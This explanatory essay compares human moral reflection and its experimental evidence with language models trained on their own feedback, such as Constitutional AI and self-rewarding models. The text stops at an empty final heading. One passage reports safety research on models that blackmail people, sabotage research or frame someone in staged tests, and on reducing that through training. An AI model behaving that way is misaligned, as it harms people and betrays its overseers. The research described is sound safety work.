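# What human moral reflection can and cannot tell us about language models training on their own feedback

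## How a person reflects and how a model trains on its own judgments

Self-feedback training trains a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) on its own judgments of its answers. The model writes an answer, the same model or a copy of it assesses the answer, and developers use the assessment to make the model more likely to give better-rated answers. Human raters used to supply nearly all such assessments. Anthropic, which develops Claude, described the best-known version of self-feedback training in 2022, and researchers have since published many others.

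Some writers compare a model's training on its own judgments with solitary reflection, in which a person thinks about a moral question without discussion or new testimony. People sometimes find a fault in their own views that way and improve as a result. If a model does something similar, findings about solitary reflection should help predict how such models turn out. How much they help depends on how alike the two processes are in where the improvement comes from, who else checks the result, whether the judge changes along with the conduct, how many rounds there are, and whether anyone lives with the consequences.

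### Reflective equilibrium

On the standard philosophical account of moral reflection, a person adjusts their principles, judgments of cases and background beliefs until they fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium. The political philosopher John Rawls named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Norman Daniels later developed it in more detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

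The method starts from what Rawls called considered judgments, the moral views a person forms while reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and with nothing to gain or lose from the answer. Rawls also excluded judgments the person holds with hesitation. The person then looks for general principles that account for the remaining judgments and tries to resolve any conflicts between the two.

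Suppose a woman eats chicken most days and sees nothing wrong with it. She also believes that it is wrong to make an animal suffer for a minor pleasure. She has known for years how farmed chickens live, and one evening she realizes that her dinner is wrong by her own principle. She has to change either the principle or what she eats.

She may give up the judgment and stop buying chicken, or she may decide that the principle was too crude. In *Day 4*, a philosophical dialogue about veganism, one speaker asks about clams, and then about the trillions of insects that plant farming kills every year. The other replies that insects are much less likely to feel pain, that we would have to give up far more to spare them, and that nobody raises them in horrible conditions first. Anyone who accepts this reply has replaced a simple principle with one that weighs the likelihood of pain against how much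 we would have to give up to stop causing it. The new principle still counts against buying chicken, but a different amendment could allow it.

Such amendments can look suspicious. The *Pulp Fiction Illustration of Reflective Equilibrium*, a university teaching example, follows the film's hitman Jules as he explains that he won't eat filthy animals and that an animal that eats its own feces is filthy. When his partner brings up dogs, Jules makes an exception for animals with enough personality, and his judgment about what to eat doesn't change. The exception may be an honest refinement or just an excuse, and checking principles against cases won't always show which.

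This is one reason Rawls and Daniels wanted more than a match between principles and cases. They called that match alone narrow reflective equilibrium. In the wide version, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about psychology, society or the nature of persons. Daniels added an independence constraint, which requires the background theories to have support from somewhere other than the judgments they help to defend. What biologists know about pain in birds meets this constraint, but a belief that chickens feel nothing fails it if the woman adopts that belief because she wants to keep eating them.

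Either a principle or a judgment about a case can be revised. Rawls called even our firmest convictions "provisional fixed points". Daniels, in the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject, gives an example in which people revise a judgment. Many people think that rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. Then they notice that everyone ages but nobody changes race, so a rule about age applied over whole lives need not treat one person worse than another. Some of them change their minds without being told anything new.

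Two cautions apply to any comparison between this and a machine. First, reflective equilibrium is mainly an account of what justifies a moral view, and only partly a description of how people think. *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* contrasts Daniels's deliberately non-psychological version with Rawls's own, which was partly psychological. Experiments would have to show whether people who reflect in private end up with better views. Second, the woman might reach a perfectly good equilibrium and still order the chicken. *A meaty problem*, a thesis on the ethics of eating meat, observes that most people care about animals and eat them with a clear conscience, and that even those convinced by the arguments often lack the motivation to stop. It traces this partly to what they expect of the people around them.

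### Weights, updates and preferences

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called its weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn a piece of text into probabilities for the next word or word fragment. The weights store what the model has learned, and training changes them.

For each training example, developers define a loss L, a number that is high when the model's output is far from the output they want. Calculus then gives the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the weights would raise the loss fastest. A gradient update takes a small step the opposite way:

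θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L(θ(old))

Here θ is all the weights together and η is the step size. Training repeats this step a very large number of times. Each repetition shifts the weights slightly and makes some answers more likely than others, without anyone inserting a rule or deleting a belief.

A model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict a vast body of text. Fine-tuning continues on a smaller set of chosen examples. Preference training deals with cases where a good answer is easier to recognise than to write. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. From many such choices developers train a second model, the reward model or preference model, to give each answer a score r, such that

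P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean each answer has an even chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead means the higher-scoring answer has about an 88 percent chance. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes answers (in this role it is called the policy), the reward model scores them, and gradient updates make high-scoring answers more probable. When the raters are human, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the policy directly on the pairs of answers.

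Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, replaces human raters with a model that picks the better answer. The judge is whatever scores or compares answers during training. In self-feedback training, the policy (the model being trained) and the judge are the same model or copies of it.

### Constitutional training

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's original procedure. The researchers started with a model that had been trained on human ratings only to be helpful, so it would assist with almost anything. They also used 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, of which people wrote 42,496 and a model wrote the rest.

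In one example, the prompt is a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The program then adds an instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in that answer. The model writes that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be against the law. Next, the program instructs the model to rewrite its answer, and the model advises against the idea. These instructions come from a constitution, a written set of principles used to judge answers during training. In 2022 it had sixteen short principles for this stage, which the researchers admit they chose ad hoc. The program drew one at random for each revision and made four revisions per prompt.

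Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the original prompts paired with the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers so that it would stay useful. The training data left out the first drafts and the critiques, so the new model learned to give the revised answer straight away.

Bai and colleagues found that many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated. When they left out the critique and asked for a revision directly, small models did worse but large ones did about as well. In the original experiments, then, the step that most resembles reflection made little measurable difference in the largest models. Bai and colleagues kept it partly because it makes the reasoning visible.

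The second half is RLAIF, in which the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model, usually a plain pretrained one, receives the conversation, both answers, and a randomly drawn principle. One principle asks which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The researchers used the probabilities that the feedback model assigned to the two options as graded labels, which worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities clustered near 0 and 100 percent, and the researchers had to limit them to between 40 and 60 percent to stop the policy from learning extreme responses.

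They then mixed these 182,831 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a preference model on the combined data, and used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers found the resulting models significantly less harmful than models trained on human feedback. People still wrote the principles and many of the prompts, and they supplied every helpfulness label.

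The word "self" is also used loosely here, because the answers, the comparisons and the final scores come from different, though closely related, models. The weights of the preference model, which produces the final scores, stay fixed while the policy trains.

### Self-rewarding training

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a single model both to follow instructions and to grade answers. They started with Llama 2 70B, an openly available model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading answers. They called the result M1.

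M1 wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded them out of five, with one point each for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It graded each answer three times, and the average was the answer's score. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair, unless they tied. This produced 3,964 pairs, and training M1 on them with DPO gave M2. M2 then wrote and graded its own answers, which produced 6,942 pairs for training M3.

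This is a moving judge, meaning that its weights change as the policy trains, either because the two share weights or because developers replace the judge each round. The judge is fixed within a round, since M1 finishes grading before the update begins. But M2 grades the next round, so the changes that the first round made to the policy also affect the judge.

The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model of the time, rose from 9.94 percent for M1 to 15.38 percent for M2 and 20.44 percent for M3. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, which Yuan and colleagues took as a sign that the training mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has. The process also relied partly on outside judgments. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, Claude 2 helped to choose when to stop each round of training, and the training data included grading examples only where their rankings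 agreed with human ones.

### Frozen and moving judges in current work

Researchers still disagree about whether the judge should stay frozen during training. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains models for chemistry, keeps it frozen on the grounds that a shifting reward can make it unclear which outputs deserve credit and can destabilise training. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) worry in *J-Zero* that a frozen judge can push the policy only towards preferences the judge already has, so further training has no effect once the policy satisfies every distinction the judge can draw.

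They therefore update their own judge, a separate reward model, every round. They don't train it on its own scores, since that could reinforce its biases. Instead, they use pairs of answers they can rank by how the answers were produced. For example, an answer assembled from solved subtasks counts as better than one written in a single go. This judge changes during training but has a partly external source of feedback, so it shouldn't be grouped with self-rewarding judges.

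Other designs go further. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026), one agent writes guidance for itself at each step, and that guidance also becomes its training reward. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) trains a question-writer, a solver and a judge in one loop without correct answers to refer to. Part of the judge's reward is for formatting its output so that a program can read the score, whether or not the score is right.

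*EvoLM* (2026) is a mixed case. The judge's weights stay fixed, but a second model writes the criteria the judge applies and trains alongside the policy, so the standard can change. Frozen self-judging is also still used, sometimes as a baseline for newer methods. In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026), a frozen copy of the starting model answers whether a response is correct, and the policy gets a reward of 1 for yes or 0 for no.

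Anthropic's current practice grew out of the 2022 procedure, but in January 2026 the company replaced its list of principles with a long document that gives reasons. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses this document to write training conversations and suitable responses, and to rank possible responses. The company can train future versions on all of this material, so an older Claude helps to judge what a newer one learns. Staff wrote the document after asking outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments.

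*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an effort to stop models from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in staged tests. The researchers first had Claude generate examples in similar scenarios and used a model as judge to keep only those where the assistant behaved well. Training on these examples lowered the rate of bad behaviour from 22 to 15 percent. Selecting examples with their regular preference model worked even less well. They suspect that the preference model, like Claude itself at the time, had a poor grasp of proper behaviour in such situations.

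Another dataset worked far better. In it, a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma, Claude drafts a reply, and Claude then rereads the exchange alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites the reply. Training on the rewritten replies lowered the rate to about 1 percent, compared with 19 percent without the rewriting step. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the replies and was then trained on them, so the model was learning from its own revisions. This result is consistent with the 2022 finding that critiques helped little, because Bai and colleagues removed the critique but kept the revision. Anthropic has applied techniques from this work to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

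### Who draws the comparison with reflection

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, was early to compare this kind of training to human reflection. In Astral Codex Ten's *Constitutional AI* (2023), he asks whether the method is a kind of perpetual motion, like teaching a model ethics by having it write an ethics textbook and then read it. He thinks not, because the training connects what a model can already say about ethics to what it does. He likens this to cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients learn to challenge thoughts such as "everyone hates me", and to ordinary self-reflection. He sometimes makes a plan, asks himself whether it fits his principles, and drops it if it doesn't, or apologises if he has already acted.

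The comparison is fair for the sequence of draft, objection and better draft, but weaker for what happens next. Alexander's apology reaches somebody, while the model's revised answers go into a file and, as he points out, the rounds of feedback end before the model goes into use. Conclusions also affect conduct differently in the two cases. The woman with the chicken may keep her conclusion and never act on it, whereas fine-tuning changes the model's conduct directly and discards the written objection.

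Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives the comparison some encouragement by applying words like "virtue" and "wisdom" to Claude. The company uses these words because it expects a model trained on human text to reason with human concepts, and because it thinks some human-like qualities may be desirable. Neither reason amounts to a claim that the training works the way reflection does.

The most thorough version of this comparison comes from philosophy. In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Brophy (2025) matches each part of Rawls's and Daniels's method of reflective equilibrium to a part of training. Pretraining text corresponds to unfiltered moral intuitions, human preference data to considered judgments, and the trained policy to moral principles. Constitutions and system prompts correspond to background theories, and the cycles of RLHF and RLAIF to working back and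 forth between judgments, principles and theories. Deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour correspond to testing a principle on hard cases.

The fit is looser than this suggests. Brophy treats constitutional principles as early considered judgments, as moral principles and as background theories, and we learn little about any of these roles from something that can fill all three.

Brophy acknowledges several places where the mapping fails. Models lack consciousness and emotion, so their "judgments" are outputs, not beliefs. Their inner workings are opaque, while reflective equilibrium requires reasons that a person can state. They have no moral agency or ends of their own. Reflection aims at justified belief, whereas alignment training aims at compliance with norms set by a company, sometimes with public relations in mind. The constitution comes from the designers and lacks the independent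 support that Daniels required of background theories. A single constitution may also be parochial.

Brophy also objects that the principles are fixed. This may be the most damaging point for the comparison, since either side could change in the chicken case, while a clash between answer and principle in the 2022 procedure always ends with a new answer. Anthropic now calls its constitution a "living document", which partly answers the objection, since the principles can change, but it is people who change them, between training runs. Brophy concludes that the designers, not the model, do the genuine reflecting. If so, his mapping describes a company revising its product and gives little support to the idea that a model can improve by thinking alone.

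A finding about people applies to a model only if the model also has the mechanism that produces it. This has to be checked for each finding, because a difference between people and models can matter to one finding and not to another. The absence of feeling matters a great deal to a finding about guilt, but it may not matter at all to a finding about how people notice contradictions, if a model can detect them by a similar process.

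If the explanation in *A meaty problem* is right, the person who accepts the argument against meat but keeps eating it does so partly because she feels pressure to do what others around her expect. A gradient update involves no such pressure, so that finding gives no reason to predict the same failure in a model. Models can be inconsistent in other ways, but it took tests on models to discover this. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe.

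## What experiments show about moral reflection done alone

The comparison between reflection and self-feedback training assumes that thinking alone about right and wrong tends to make people better. Psychologists and philosophers have tested parts of this assumption by studying whether reflection changes people's moral views, whether it improves those views, and whether people then act differently. Most of the experiments address only whether views change, and even on that question the evidence is weaker than one might expect.

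### Haidt's social intuitionist model

Much of this research responds to *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that moral reasoning seldom causes moral judgment. He wrote that people usually judge by intuition and reason afterwards to defend the result. He defined an intuition as a judgment that appears in the mind suddenly, with a feeling of approval or disapproval, and without awareness of the steps that led to it. Reasoning is slower and takes effort, and people are aware of doing it.

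Haidt's social intuitionist model has six links. Suppose a friend tells you that a man treated her badly. You immediately feel that he was in the wrong (the intuitive judgment link), and if someone asks why, you look for arguments that support what you already think (post hoc reasoning). You may put those arguments to somebody else, and if they succeed, they do so by triggering a new intuition in the listener (reasoned persuasion). Your friend's opinion also affects yours without any argument, because people tend to agree with those they like (social persuasion). In Haidt's account, these four links explain most moral judgments, and reasoning changes minds in them only through other people.

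The remaining two links cover what a person can do alone. In reasoned judgment, someone uses logic to reach a conclusion that overrides their first intuition. Haidt expected this mainly when the intuition is weak and the person has attention to spare. When the intuition is strong, he expected a "dual attitude", in which the person states the reasoned conclusion but still has the old intuition. The woman with the chicken might sincerely say that her dinner is wrong without feeling that it is.

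In private reflection, thinking about a situation triggers a second intuition that conflicts with the first, usually when the person imagines being in someone else's place. The person then follows the stronger intuition or uses a rule to choose between them. Haidt described this as an inner dialogue that makes a discussion partner unnecessary. People who compare a model's self-critique to reflection have something close to this in mind.

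He thought both links were rare because people seldom use reasoning to question their own attitudes. In one experiment he cited, students with strong opinions on the death penalty read research on both sides, accepted the studies they agreed with and criticized the others. He allowed for exceptions among philosophers and in interviews where a psychologist challenges every answer.

Haidt's claim that private reasoning is rare was a hypothesis. He had no count of how people reach their everyday judgments, and much of his evidence came from outside morality. He offered his model as a plausible alternative to older theories, not as established fact. He also didn't recommend relying on intuition, and noted that moral intuitions often lead to bad or even disastrous public policy. Training can make a language model criticise every answer it writes, so the rarity of private reasoning in people matters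 less for the comparison than its bias, since criticism helps little if it only defends the first draft.

### Moral dumbfounding

Haidt's best-known evidence is a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people condemn them and then search for reasons. They mention inbreeding or emotional damage, and the experimenter points out that neither happened. Many eventually say they can't explain why it's wrong but just know it is. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding.

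*A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) reports that in the original study, 20 percent of participants at first thought the siblings' behaviour was OK, and after failing to defend their condemnation, 32 percent did. So most people kept their judgment, but some changed it. In a later study with eight stories, the share of people who ran out of reasons but still kept their judgment ranged from 7 to 60 percent, depending on the story.

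People may also have had reasons that the experimenter didn't accept. When other researchers reused the story in 2015, most participants didn't believe that the night had done no harm to the siblings' relationship. Stanley and colleagues suggest a simpler reason, which is that Julie and Mark took a risk, and the good outcome doesn't excuse it. People similarly condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely, because he could have killed someone.

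To test this, the researchers first asked 238 people about a milder version with first cousins, and about a laboratory assistant who cooks and eats a piece of a donated corpse. People who thought harm had been more likely judged the act more wrong, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.42. Then 636 new participants each read one of the stories, followed by either three ways the act could have caused harm or three irrelevant ways the story could have gone differently, such as the cousins going to Switzerland. Reading about possible harms raised the average wrongness rating from 4.57 to 5.04 out of 7 for the cousins and from 6.11 to 6.46 for the laboratory assistant. These effects are small, at 0.23 and 0.29 standard deviations.

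This weakens the argument from dumbfounding, since a person can respond to a reason without being able to put it into words for a sceptical experimenter. It gives less support to the idea that people improve by thinking alone, because the researchers supplied the possible harms and nobody had to discover them. Disgust was also more closely related to condemnation than perceived risk was in five of the six stories for which they measured both. Stanley and colleagues accept that intuition and feeling play some part, and they cite earlier work in which people who considered reasons against their own decision rarely changed it and often became more confident in it.

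### How earlier reasoning can shape intuitions

Other critics accept that most moral judgments are quick but ask where they come from. Pizarro and Bloom (2003), in *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions*, argue that people can change their intuitions by thinking. A teacher angry with a student for missing an exam feels sympathy on learning of a death in the student's family, and can also deliberately look for such an explanation. People can also shape their intuitions by choosing what to expose themselves to, as a dieter does by avoiding the ice cream aisle. Someone who has worked out what to think about stem cell research may answer instantly from then on, so we can't learn much about how much deliberation matters by counting how often people do it.

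Pizarro and Bloom point to people whose views conflict with those of everyone around them, such as children who insist on becoming vegetarians in families that eat meat. Social pressure can't easily explain those cases. But people can also use control over their feelings to avoid improving. In one experiment they cite, participants who knew they would later have to help a person shown in a film preferred to watch an unemotional version of it.

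*Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?* (Fine, 2006) relies on experiments about stereotypes. In one, participants listened to an elderly woman called Hilda describe herself while switching off a light whenever it came on. Those who expected to work with Hilda for a cash prize described her in less stereotyped terms than the others did and were slower to switch off the light, which suggests that they were making an effort to judge her accurately. Conscious thought can therefore interrupt Haidt's intuitive judgment link, the step from intuition to judgment, before a judgment forms.

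Fine also thinks that a judgment can start out deliberate and become automatic. In another experiment, people with little prejudice rated racist jokes while doing a second task. Those who had reported a gap between how they should respond to minorities and how they would liked the jokes more when the task was distracting. Those who had reported no gap disliked the jokes either way. Fine suggests that the people who reported no gap may have trained themselves out of the prejudice, but the researchers compared the two groups at only one time, and some of these people may never have had the prejudice.

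Both replies make a good case that private thought can change moral judgment, particularly over years, but neither measures how often it does. Fine says that she is extrapolating from stereotypes to morality. Several of the conditions she expects to improve judgment, such as having to justify it, also involve other people.

### Experiments that make people reflect

A direct test of moral reflection is to prompt some people to reflect and compare their answers with those of people who weren't prompted. Paxton, Ungar and Greene tried this in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012), using the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, though the tempting answer is ten. Solving the puzzles was meant to make people more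 reflective before they faced moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one man in front of a runaway trolley to save five.

Among 92 participants, those who did the puzzles first rated the sacrifices as more acceptable, averaging 3.77 against 3.25 on a seven-point scale. The effect was moderate (0.43 standard deviations) and only just reached statistical significance.

Most later attempts failed to find this effect. Pereira's (2024) *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)* used newer puzzles because many online survey takers know the old ones. With 160 participants, the difference was not significant and ran slightly the other way (2.74 for those who did the puzzles first, 2.96 for the rest). Pereira reports two other failures, one with about 300 people and one with 82. The original researchers repeated the result in 2014 with a different dilemma,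 but the statistics Pereira gives for that comparison imply only about 17 participants. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failures, one of which appears to be Pereira's.

Pereira at first found that people who solved more puzzles before the dilemmas were more willing to accept a sacrifice. Then he noticed that one participant had finished the whole survey in 95 seconds with a perfect puzzle score. Without that participant, the correlation was no longer significant.

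Paxton and colleagues' second experiment used the incest story. Participants read a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong, and some had time to think it over before answering. Argument strength made more difference to those who had time. Herec, Sykora and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, repeated this with 347 Czech students and then with 717, giving some of them two minutes to think. Neither study showed that the extra time made a strong argument more persuasive. In the larger study, strong arguments were very slightly more persuasive than weak ones, whether or not people had time to reflect.

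In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) varied what people thought about, whereas the experiments above varied how much they thought. They told some participants to think of reasons that would justify each answer and others to go with their gut. Everyone then judged 48 dilemmas, which were twelve scenarios with four versions each. The versions differed in whether the proposed act would do more good than harm or more harm than good, and in whether a moral rule forbade the act or called for it.

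The four versions are needed because the usual trolley dilemma can't separate three possible motives. Someone who would push the man may care a great deal about the five lives, may care little about the rule against killing, or may simply prefer acting to doing nothing. Ng and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates a separate number between 0 and 1 for sensitivity to consequences (C) and for sensitivity to norms (N), and another for the tendency towards inaction (I). In a dilemma of the trolley kind, the probability that someone accepts the sacrifice is

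P(accept) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

So acceptance goes up when people care more about consequences, but also when they care less about the rule.

*Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 participants. In all three, thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to norms. They were more likely to reject acts that caused harm and to support acts that prevented it, and the time they spent didn't explain the difference. Sensitivity to consequences rose only in the second experiment. In the third, another group paused to think about their intuitions, and their sensitivity to norms did not rise in the same way.

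This is better evidence than the puzzle studies provide, since the effect appeared three times and the researchers preregistered two of the experiments. But the result depends on the measure. When Ng and colleagues scored the first experiment in the traditional way, using only the dilemmas that resemble the trolley case, thinking about reasons had no detectable effect (0.07 standard deviations). The participants also weren't reflecting entirely alone. In at least the first experiment, the instructions told those in the reasons group that they would have to explain some of their decisions at the end, and people may reason differently when they expect an audience.

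Other researchers have measured how reflective people already are. Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014), in *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?*, found that high scorers on the Cognitive Reflection Test tended to call an act wrong regardless of custom only if it was harmful in itself, such as fraud. Low scorers were more likely to say that even wearing pyjamas to work was wrong regardless of custom. Byrd and Conway, in *Not all who ponder count costs*, report that people who are better at arithmetic puzzles tend to care more about outcomes, while people who are better at logical puzzles tend to care more about both outcomes and rules. These are correlations, and reflective people may differ from others in many ways unrelated to reflection.

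### A semester of moral philosophy

A few minutes in a laboratory may be too little time to rethink a moral view. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) compared 137 Princeton students taking an introductory moral philosophy course with 62 students who weren't taking it. At the start and end of the semester, both groups rated 14 controversial practices on a seven-point scale from morally wrong to morally right. The course didn't reach seatbelt laws or vaccine mandates, and views on those didn't change, so the main analysis covers the other 12, which include abortion, the death penalty, eating meat and buying luxuries instead of giving to charity.

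The philosophy students' ratings moved 0.26 points more than the other students' (95 percent interval, 0.13 to 0.38). The average difference is modest, but the philosophy students were also significantly more likely to switch sides on an issue. Views on meat and luxury spending changed most, and views on abortion hardly changed.

The students also rated how much they relied on deliberation and on intuition for each judgment. Over the semester, the philosophy students came to rely more on deliberation and less on intuition, and they grew more confident. Only the drop in reliance on intuition predicted a change of view, and the biggest changes came from students who had relied heavily on intuition at first and then largely stopped. Students who said they deliberated more became more confident in their judgments but were no more likely to change them.

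That last result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that thinking harder corrects moral mistakes. It fits Haidt's picture of reasoning as a defence lawyer, although his model would predict the most change among students with weak intuitions, and the opposite happened. Oktar and colleagues suggest that the course changed minds by giving students reasons to distrust their first reactions. But a one-point drop in reliance on intuition went with only about 0.04 points more movement in a view, and all these figures depend on students' own reports of how they think.

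The students also did not reflect alone. They read philosophers who disagreed with each other, heard arguments on both sides and talked in class (discussion has its own effects, covered later). The study did not randomly assign students to the course, although the two groups started with similar views and similar scores on thinking style. To test something closer to private self-examination, the researchers had half of the philosophy students reflect in their weekly discussions on how intuition can bias judgment, while the other half reflected on that week's material. This made almost no measurable difference, though the researchers note that the study may have been too small to detect one.

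### Order effects in professional philosophers

If practice at reflection makes people's moral judgment more reliable, professional philosophers should have more reliable moral judgment than other people. They seem to be more reflective. *One Way To Do Philosophy*, a post on a philosophy researcher's blog, cites a survey of 4,000 people in which those with philosophical training did up to three times better on reflection tests than those without.

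Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether philosophers' judgments about moral cases depend on the order of the cases. For example, people who have just considered pushing a man in front of a trolley may judge differently whether it is acceptable to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. The order shouldn't matter, since the cases are the same either way. The pairs of cases contrasted intending a death with merely foreseeing it, acting with failing to act, and careless people who had good luck with careless people who had bad luck. Philosophers' answers depended on the order about as much as other people's did.

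The order of the cases also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This is a particular problem for reflective equilibrium. Someone who works from cases to principles could arrive at a different principle just by considering the cases in a different order, and the result would feel coherent either way.

More reflection didn't reduce order effects or framing effects in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015). Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. These participants were still influenced by the order of the cases and by whether the same outcomes were described as lives saved or lives lost. An earlier draft, *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*,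 adds that philosophers who claimed expertise on these very issues were no less susceptible.

The delay in this experiment is one of the closest things in the literature to a test of solitary reflection, and the instructions even pointed participants towards the right kind of check. The pause was brief and the puzzle artificial, and a philosopher who has spent years on a question may hold a more settled view of it. But a person who reflects alone has no obvious way to notice that the order of the cases swayed them, because their judgment seems to them to come from the case itself.

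### What counts as improvement

None of these experiments shows directly whether reflection made anyone's moral views better or worse. To show that, researchers would need to know which views are correct, and they study controversies because people disagree about them. If the woman with the chicken concludes that her dinner is wrong, her view has improved only if eating chicken is wrong. Oktar and colleagues measured only how far views moved, regardless of direction, so their main result would be the same if every student had moved towards error.

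Researchers therefore use substitutes. In the trolley studies, accepting the sacrifice is often treated as the more thoughtful answer, which assumes the utilitarian view that only the total outcome matters. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of studies using the same statistical model as Ng and colleagues, people with stronger psychopathic traits care less about both consequences and norms, and are less inclined to hold back from acting. By the formula above, such a person may accept the sacrifice more often, and so be counted as more thoughtful, while caring less about the five people it would save.

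Consistency is a safer measure, because hardly anyone thinks the order in which two cases are presented should decide which is wrong. But it can expose only some errors. Someone who condemns every stranger is consistent, but that doesn't make their views good.

Courses in professional ethics use agreed rules as the standard, such as not running an experiment on people without approval from a review board. Oktar and colleagues cite pooled effects of 0.29 standard deviations for business ethics courses and 0.48 for science ethics courses, on measures that include awareness of ethical issues as well as giving the approved answer. Much of that could come from learning what the profession expects. The research behind Fine's argument instead measures whether people respond to minorities as they themselves think they should. This avoids imposing a view on anyone, but a committed racist could fully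 meet his own standard.

Constitutional training has the same difficulty. Researchers can measure whether a model has moved towards its constitution, but this doesn't show whether the constitution is good.

### Whether people act on what they conclude

Haidt argued that moral conduct follows moral emotion more closely than it follows moral reasoning. One way to test this is to study ethics professors, who think about right and wrong for a living. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields. They asked about behaviour including voting, giving to charity, donating blood, keeping in touch with one's mother, answering students' emails and eating meat, and checked some of the answers against records or observed behaviour.

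The ethicists held stricter views on some issues, but they did not behave clearly better than both other groups on any issue. About 60 percent of them rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19 percent of the professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 percent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, a rate not clearly different from those of the other groups.

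A survey like this can't show how the same people would have behaved without a career in ethics. Perhaps the field attracts people who worry about their own conduct and who would have behaved worse without it. Ethicists also spend much of their time on abstract theory that has little to do with answering emails. Still, if moral reflection had a large effect on conduct, some sign of it should have appeared among people who reflect so much.

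Schwitzgebel, Brad Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,143 students in philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving, and examined campus restaurant receipts for 495 of them. Before the classes, 52 percent of larger purchases in both groups included meat. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45 percent among students who had studied meat and stayed the same among the others. The students had read an article arguing for a conclusion, some had watched a video, and all could discuss the issue for fifty minutes with a teaching assistant and their classmates. The study had no group that only reflected on the issue alone.

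## Why judging oneself can improve conduct without new information

A person reflecting alone and a model training on its own judgments get no new evidence about right and wrong, so it is hard to see how either could improve. If a model already knows which answers are harmful, it shouldn't write them, and if it doesn't know, its judgments should be useless for training. Young (2026) describes this puzzle in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* and links it to the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that processing data can't increase the information they contain about anything else. The constitution does come from outside the model, but an instruction to choose the less harmful response doesn't explain what harm is.

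The same puzzle arises with people, who can learn something without observing anything new. Lombrozo reviews such cases in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*. For example, someone may know that it's Wednesday and that they should avoid a certain car park on Wednesdays, but still drive there because they didn't connect the two facts. In one study she describes, participants judged arguments without knowing that they had written some of them earlier. They correctly rejected their own invalid arguments about two-thirds of the time, so they could often recognise mistakes they had made.

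According to Lombrozo, thinking makes knowledge accessible by putting it into a form a person can use. This fits the case of the woman with the chicken, who knew the principle and the facts for years before she connected them. For a model, the main question is whether its judgments contain anything useful that its conduct lacks.

### Checking an answer and writing one

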